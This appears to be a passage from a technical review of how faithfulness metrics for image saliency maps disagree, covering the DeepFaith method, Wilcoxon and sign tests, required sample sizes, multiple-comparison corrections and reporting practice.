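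Each method's average rank is the mean of its ranks on the individual metrics. If the metrics had agreed, the best method would have had an average rank of 1. The new method's average ranks were between 2.9 and 4.4 on these six image tasks. The best existing method was layer-wise relevance propagation on three of the tasks, and KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ on one each. But layer-wise relevance propagation was among the worst methods when the network was a vision transformer, with average ranks of 10.2 and 12.0.

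### Measurement error or different questions

One explanation for these conflicts is that the metrics measure the same thing imperfectly. They would then be like thermometers that give different readings in the same room, and the sensible response would be to find out which ones are faulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reports a conclusion that fits this view: Miró-Nicolau and colleagues judged some faithfulness metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

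The other explanation is that "faithfulness" can mean either that the marked region is sufficient for the prediction or that it is necessary. Suppose a network can recognise a zebra from either its head or its flank, and a map marks only the head. If the tester keeps only the head, the network's score stays high, so the map does very well on this test. If the tester removes only the head, the score also stays high because the flank is still there, so the map does very badly. Both results are correct, since the head is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this distinction may underlie some of the differences between their metrics.

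Shanklin, Němeček and Biega develop the second explanation in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They write a faithfulness metric in the form

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

where *e* is the explanation, ν determines which altered inputs ω to compare with the original, ℓ assesses the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the assessments. They express eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table gives four of these.

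| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts as a good result | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random alterations | The map predicts the change in the score | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without its top features | The score falls | Single comparison |
| AOPC | The input after each removal step | The score falls | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features | The score stays high | Single comparison |

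Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the inputs they compare. Infidelity and sufficiency also differ in what they treat as a good result.

An example with four features shows how much metrics can disagree. The model's score is 20 with all the features present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Features 3 and 4 can largely replace each other, so removing both lowers it by 19. Shanklin and colleagues compare three maps for this example, computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness from each map's two highest-valued features.

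| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is best on one metric, and any two metrics rank at least two of the maps in opposite orders. The first map gives the exact effect of removing each single feature, which is all that infidelity tests in this example, but it misses the joint effect of features 3 and 4. The model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. But Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to produce the reversals, so the example doesn't show how often they happen with real networks.

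If metrics measure different things, the choice between them has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. The paper's main case is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, listing the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. This is a reasonable account of how the score breaks down, but poor advice for an applicant who wants to know what to check or change, because correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

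### What each explanation predicts

In the CIFAR-10 study, the two removal orders gave nearly opposite rankings even after averaging over 10,000 images. Random error should shrink with averaging, so it probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

Systematic error is harder to rule out, because averaging doesn't remove it. If unnatural images cause the disagreement, replacing the removed pixels with more natural values should bring the metrics closer together. Rong and colleagues found this for the two removal orders when they filled in pixels from their neighbours. The ImageNet scores from Vandersmissen and Oramas also fit this explanation. ROAD is a version of deletion that uses this kind of filling, but it ranks saliency methods much more like insertion than like deletion.

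ROAD and insertion may agree partly because both penalise grainy maps, such as those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. When ROAD removes scattered pixels, it fills them in from intact neighbours, which restores much of the lost information. Insertion places the scattered pixels on an empty background, where they show the classifier little of an object. Layer-wise relevance propagation also produces fine-grained maps but still came third on ROAD, so graininess can't be the only factor.

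If the metrics measure different things, they should still disagree to some extent when the altered images look natural. This happened with FunnyBirds, where removing a part leaves no hole in the image. Different methods still scored best on completeness and correctness with two of the three networks.

Metrics that test similar things should agree with each other, but they don't always. Insertion and Average Drop both test whether the marked pixels are enough for the prediction, and their correlation is 0.93. The correlation is only −0.33 between deletion and ROAD, which both test what happens when the marked pixels are removed. In this study, agreement apparently depended more on how the metrics replaced pixels than on what they tested.

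Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. Shanklin and colleagues argue against measurement error on the grounds that the metrics define different quantities, not just different ways of estimating one. This isn't conclusive, because two different quantities can indicate the same thing, as temperature and a blood test can both indicate an infection. They do acknowledge that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could count as either a difference in meaning or a difference in measurement.

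Gevaert and colleagues recommend choosing metrics with high alphas and low correlations with each other. This makes sense if each metric measures a different property, but if they are all meant to measure the same one, a low correlation suggests that at least one of them measures it poorly. Requiring a high alpha excludes the noisiest metrics, but a metric with a strong and consistent bias of its own could still meet both criteria.

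### Training an explainer on ten metrics

DeepFaith, the new method from Guo and colleagues, treats the conflict as a problem to optimise away. It is a neural network that produces saliency maps, and its training has three stages:

1. Make maps for each input with existing methods and discard near-duplicates.
2. Score the remaining maps with ten faithfulness metrics and keep only those that pass a threshold on every one.
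3. Train the network to imitate these maps, then gradually shift to a second goal, a high correlation between the total saliency of a set of features and the effect of removing that set.

Guo and colleagues prove that one map can be optimal on all ten metrics if some map has the best possible correlation for every collection of feature sets. Their proof requires that a set with more total saliency never has a smaller effect than a set with less.

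The four-feature model shows that such a map need not exist. To match the effects of removing single features, a map must give feature 1 the highest value, followed by 2, 3 and 4. Features 1 and 2 together must then have more saliency than features 3 and 4 together. But removing 1 and 2 lowers the score by 14, and removing 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so 3 and 4 together must have more saliency than 1 and 2. No four values can meet both requirements, so the theorem doesn't apply to this model. It probably doesn't apply to most image classifiers either, because they can often recognise an object from any one of several parts.

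DeepFaith had or tied for the best average rank on all 12 tasks, which covered images, text and tables. But a method can rank well and still score poorly. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, DeepFaith's average correlation between the saliency of feature sets and their effects was only 0.026, even though it was trained partly to increase a correlation of this kind. The comparison may also have been unfair to LIME and KernelSHAP, two older methods, which had only ten samples each to estimate the importance of every part of an image.

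The greater concern is that Guo and colleagues used the same ten metrics to select the training maps and to evaluate the results. They tested on separate examples, which guards against memorising particular images but not against learning the metrics' shared biases. If maps that exploit the network's response to unnatural images score well on deletion, an explainer trained on deletion scores can learn to produce them. Its score would then rise without the maps becoming more faithful. The same can happen, more slowly, when a developer repeatedly adjusts a saliency method to improve its benchmark score.

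A metric not used in training would be a better test, especially one that avoids unnatural images. Testing DeepFaith with a changed classifier would also be useful. Once trained, DeepFaith produces its maps from the input alone. Without retraining, it will therefore produce the same maps for an updated classifier, even if that classifier relies on different parts of the image.

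## How to run a comparison and how many images it needs

A developer choosing a saliency method may be unable to settle which metric is right, but can still find out which method scores better on their own images and model. Gevaert and colleagues propose a procedure for this:

1. Choose a baseline, such as random values or an edge detector.
2. If the use case doesn't suggest particular metrics, run a pilot that scores a few images with many metrics and replacement values.
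3. Keep the metrics that have a high Krippendorff's alpha in the pilot and correlate little with each other.
4. Score the full set of images and test each method against the baseline with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.
5. Compare the leading methods with each other, using the same test and their win rates, and take computing time into account.

They demonstrated the procedure on ImageNet with random values as the baseline and a pilot of 64 images. They first dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. Among the remaining metrics, versions of the same metric with different replacement values correlated strongly, so they kept the version with the highest alpha. Deletion and IROF also correlated strongly with each other, and of the two they kept IROF because the images were large.

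DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM did well against the baseline. LIME and KernelSHAP performed comparably but took much more computation. In the final comparison, between the two methods left from the original 14, Grad-CAM scored better on most metrics, but DeepSHAP was clearly better on IROF and Minimal Subset. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that a developer might use only Grad-CAM because it needs much less computation.

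Someone without the time for such a test could start from a published ranking. The benchmark in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* combines rankings from many settings into one, which reduces the influence of any single setting. But a ranking averaged over many models can still be wrong for the model someone is using.

### What the alpha filter selects

Gevaert and colleagues filter metrics by alpha so that fewer images are enough to draw conclusions about a dataset. This doesn't necessarily make the conclusions more accurate, because a metric can be consistently wrong. On the mosaics of mountain dogs, for example, sensitivity would easily pass the filter with an alpha of 0.98, but its alpha was probably that high because one method's maps had hardly any negative values.

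The filter can also reject a useful metric. If one of two methods wins on 75% of the images, alpha is only about 0.25, yet a modest number of images would be enough to identify the winner.

A pilot of 64 images also gives only a rough estimate of alpha. With 14 methods and a true alpha of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.03 if the disagreement is spread evenly over the methods. Metrics close to the cut-off may therefore pass or fail by chance.

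It seems safer to check the metrics against uninformative maps first. A developer could drop any metric that ranks random values or an edge detector above most of the real methods, then use alpha to choose among the rest. The main test should use new images, because a metric chosen for its consistency on the pilot images will tend to look more consistent on them than it really is.

A metric that returned random numbers would not correlate with any other metric, so low correlation is not a merit in itself either. As with replacement values, comparing the rankings of the methods better shows whether two metrics would lead to different choices.

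### When the Wilcoxon test and the win rate disagree

Significance tests against a baseline are common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 15 papers that use them. The Wilcoxon test is suitable because it compares two maps of the same image and doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. But it accounts for the size of the differences, which the win rate ignores, so the test and the win rate can favour different methods.

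Suppose method A beats method B on 60 of 100 images, but each of B's 40 wins is larger than any of A's. Ranked by size, A's wins take ranks 1 to 60, which add up to 1,830, and B's take ranks 61 to 100, which add up to 3,220. If the methods did not differ, each sum would be around 2,525. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test therefore favours B (*p* ≈ 0.02), even though A wins on 60% of the images.

The win rate and the Wilcoxon test can favor different methods without either being wrong. The win rate better predicts which method will score higher on the next image, while the Wilcoxon test gives more weight to images where the methods' scores differ most. Anyone who reports a win rate only after a significant Wilcoxon test, as Gevaert and colleagues do, should also check that both favor the same method.

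A small *p*-value doesn't mean that the difference is large. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) compared XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, with several others:

| Comparison | *p* | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI and Grad-CAM | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.063 |
| XRAI and smoothed Integrated Gradients | 4 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.044 |
| Grad-CAM and smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | −0.013 |

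The second comparison has a smaller effect than the first but the smallest *p*-value, probably because XRAI's advantage over smoothed Integrated Gradients varied less from image to image. The third comparison isn't significant, so the order of those two methods is still unknown.

### How many images a win rate needs

The sign test checks the win rate directly. It counts the images on which method A wins and calculates how likely such a count would be if each method won half the time. It leaves out images on which the two methods tie.

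The numbers in this part are a calculation and don't come from a published experiment. Let *w* be the true win rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level in a two-sided test, the number of images must be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The formula assumes that the images are independent draws from the population the developer cares about. The last two columns of the table apply when the developer makes several comparisons and corrects for them.

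| True win rate | One comparison | Ten comparisons | 91 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 783 | 1,329 | 1,843 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 330 | 458 |
| 0.70 | 47 | 81 | 112 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 34 | 48 |

With 20 images, for example, a method must win on at least 15 for the result to be significant. A method with a true win rate of 0.80 does so about 80% of the time.

Detecting a win rate half as far from 0.5 takes about four times as many images. By the same calculation, the 256 images that Gevaert and colleagues used per dataset are enough to detect a win rate of about 0.59. The 100 aircraft photographs in Gomez and Mouchère's study are enough to detect about 0.64, and Tomsett and colleagues' 10,000 photographs are enough to detect 0.514. A win rate of 0.514 would hardly help anyone choose a method for a single image.

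The Wilcoxon test often needs fewer images than the sign test, about two thirds as many if the differences are normally distributed and small compared with their spread. Using the sign test to plan the number of images is therefore cautious.

These numbers also apply to each group of images separately. Only 16% of Tomsett and colleagues' photographs had a confidence of 0.8 or less. Detecting a win rate of 0.60 among such images takes 194 of them, which would mean drawing about 1,200 photographs at random. It would take less work to sample the less confident images separately and then weight the results when computing an overall figure.

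### Correcting for many comparisons

With 14 methods there are 91 pairs to compare. If all the methods were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still find a "significant" difference in about four or five of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 91 comparisons would need a *p*-value below 0.00055. The Holm-Bonferroni correction is less strict but gives the same protection:

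1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/91, the next with 0.05/90, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is too large, and treat it and all the remaining ones as not significant.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies this correction within each combination of a metric and a network.

Correcting for multiple tests can change the conclusion of a comparison. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested whether each of five metrics separated 11 saliency methods. For Faithfulness Estimate, which correlates saliency with drops in the score, the *p*-value rose from 0.011 to 0.055 after the Bonferroni correction. They treat this result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the methods are equal.

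It is best to reduce the number of comparisons before looking at the results. Five finalists have only ten pairs, and a developer who wants to know whether a new method beats the current one needs a single test. But if the finalists are chosen and tested on the same images, part of the winner's lead may be luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns explanations of a network's internal components, warns that uncorrected intervals are too optimistic when someone scans many candidates and picks the best-looking one. Testing the finalists on new images avoids this bias.

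Stopping a comparison as soon as the result becomes significant causes a similar problem, because each extra check is another chance of a false positive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks them. With ordinary tests, the developer should fix the number of images in advance.

### Which images count as independent

A large sample can still represent the wrong population. Gomez and Mouchère drew the same number of images from every class, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Suppose one method beats another on 80% of the images that show a rare condition and on 45% of the rest. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, it wins on 62.5% of images. If only a tenth of the images in real use show the condition, it wins on 48.5%, and the other method is the better choice.

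Related images also provide less information than their number suggests. If *N* images come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. With four scans from each of 50 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 scans are worth only 80.

The same applies to repeated training runs. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* compared two ways of training an image encoder with Wilcoxon tests on 8,646 pairs of scores, which came from the same 2,882 test images under three random seeds. If an image's results had a correlation of 0.5 between seeds, the pairs would be equivalent to about 4,300 independent ones. All the differences had *p*-values far below 0.001, so most would probably remain significant after accounting for this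 correlation, but some of the effects were small.

Sometimes the relevant sample is a set of networks. Nishankar and colleagues scored 1,000 images with eight networks (one convolutional network and seven vision transformers of various designs). They used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each network and checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. For Faithfulness Correlation the *p*-value was 0.57, so they conclude that this metric doesn't separate the methods under their settings.

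That conclusion is about rankings that hold across networks. With eight networks, two methods' average ranks had to differ by 5.34 places out of 11 to count as different in the follow-up comparisons. A developer with one network needs a test across images, which could give a different answer. On the transformer MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ had a mean score of 0.068 and SmoothGrad had −0.072, and the standard deviation across images was typically about 0.23. If each mean came from 1,000 independent images, the gap between them is about 13 standard errors. The metric may therefore separate methods on one network but rank them differently on another.

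### The minimum benchmark size

Gomez and Mouchère start with a finished benchmark and ask how much smaller it could have been. The winner is the method that ranks first on the most images, and the minimum benchmark size is the smallest share of the images that keeps the same winner with at least 95% probability.

The table gives this share for their ResNet-50 networks, averaged over five datasets and eight metrics, with two of their training settings.

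| Methods compared | Ordinary training | Perturbed batches and focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Class-activation | 47.3% | 28.5% |
| Gradient-based | 25.8% | 22.7% |
| Perturbation-based | 70.0% | 75.6% |
| Score-CAM, RISE and SmoothGrad | 81.1% | 75.5% |

In a benchmark of 200 images, the minimum number of images needed for class-activation methods would fall from about 95 to 57. Perturbation-based methods needed more images after the change in training, even though their average alpha rose by 11 points. This can happen because alpha depends on the whole ranking, while the minimum depends only on how often the winner comes first compared with its closest rival. Training can make the lower ranks more consistent without increasing the winner's lead.

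These percentages are hard to interpret because the calculation is flawed. Gomez and Mouchère define the problem as drawing a subset of the images without replacement, so no image can appear twice. But they compute the probabilities with a multinomial formula, which describes drawing with replacement.

Suppose method A ranks above method B on 110 of 200 images. A subset of about 115 images drawn without replacement keeps A in the lead with 95% probability. Drawing with replacement takes about 270 images, more than the benchmark contains. This is because drawing all 200 images without replacement always reproduces the original result, while 200 draws with replacement can miss many of the images A won. The formula assumes replacement, so it overstates how many images are needed, especially when the two methods win on similar numbers of images.

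The multinomial formula gives the number of new images needed to find the same winner, assuming the observed shares of first places are the true ones. This is arguably more useful than drawing without replacement, which only shows how many of the existing images are needed to reproduce the benchmark's own result, whether or not that result is right.

To save computing time, Gomez and Mouchère also evaluated only outcomes in which every method ranks first on an even number of images. This distorts the result for very small subsets. Suppose three methods rank first on 50%, 30% and 20% of the images. In a draw of two images, the leading method ranks first on both with probability 0.25. If we leave out every outcome in which two methods rank first on one image each, the calculated probability rises to 0.66. The distortion should be much smaller with dozens of images.

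A simpler check is to resample the images many times, with replacement, and record how often the ranking changes. *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024) did this with 1,000 resamples for models that outline organs in medical scans. Rankings varied most on a test set of 59 scans, less on one of 743, and least on one of 5,160. The ranks of the best and worst models were fairly stable, while those in the middle changed more.

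*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses language models to judge explanations, found that samples of 100 preserved 93.4% of the pairwise orderings from the full data on average, and samples of 300 preserved 96.7%. This suggests that tripling the sample may settle the order of only a few more pairs, although the figures don't transfer directly to faithfulness metrics. The remaining pairs probably have win rates close to one half.

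### What to report

Mean scores alone omit most of what a reader needs to judge a comparison. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, for example, Integrated Gradients averaged 83.1 on one metric and the paper's own method averaged 80.2, but the spreads across images were 9.7 and 13.3, several times the gap between the means.

The next table shows what a fuller report could contain for two invented methods, A and B.

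| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the images were chosen | 600 test photographs drawn at random, including those the model misclassified |
| Spread across images | The median difference was 0.04 in favour of A, and the middle half of the differences ran from −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Win rate | A won on 354 images, or 59%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 63% |
| Results by image group | A won on 64% of the 400 high-confidence images and 49% of the other 200 |
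| Replacement value | Blur; with neighbour-based filling, A's win rate was 57% |
| Baselines | A beat random values on 88% of the images and an edge detector on 71%; B did so on 85% and 66% |

Here A is the better choice overall, but it shows no advantage on images where the model is less confident. A radiologist who mainly looks at maps of doubtful cases would have no reason to prefer it. Both methods also score worse than the edge-detector baseline on more than a quarter of the images.

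The report should also include settings such as the number of pixels removed, the model output used as the score, and any random seeds. The most useful addition is a file with every method's score on every image, which lets readers compute alpha, win rates or results for their own groups of images without rerunning the test. Nishankar and colleagues plan to release such a file for their benchmark.
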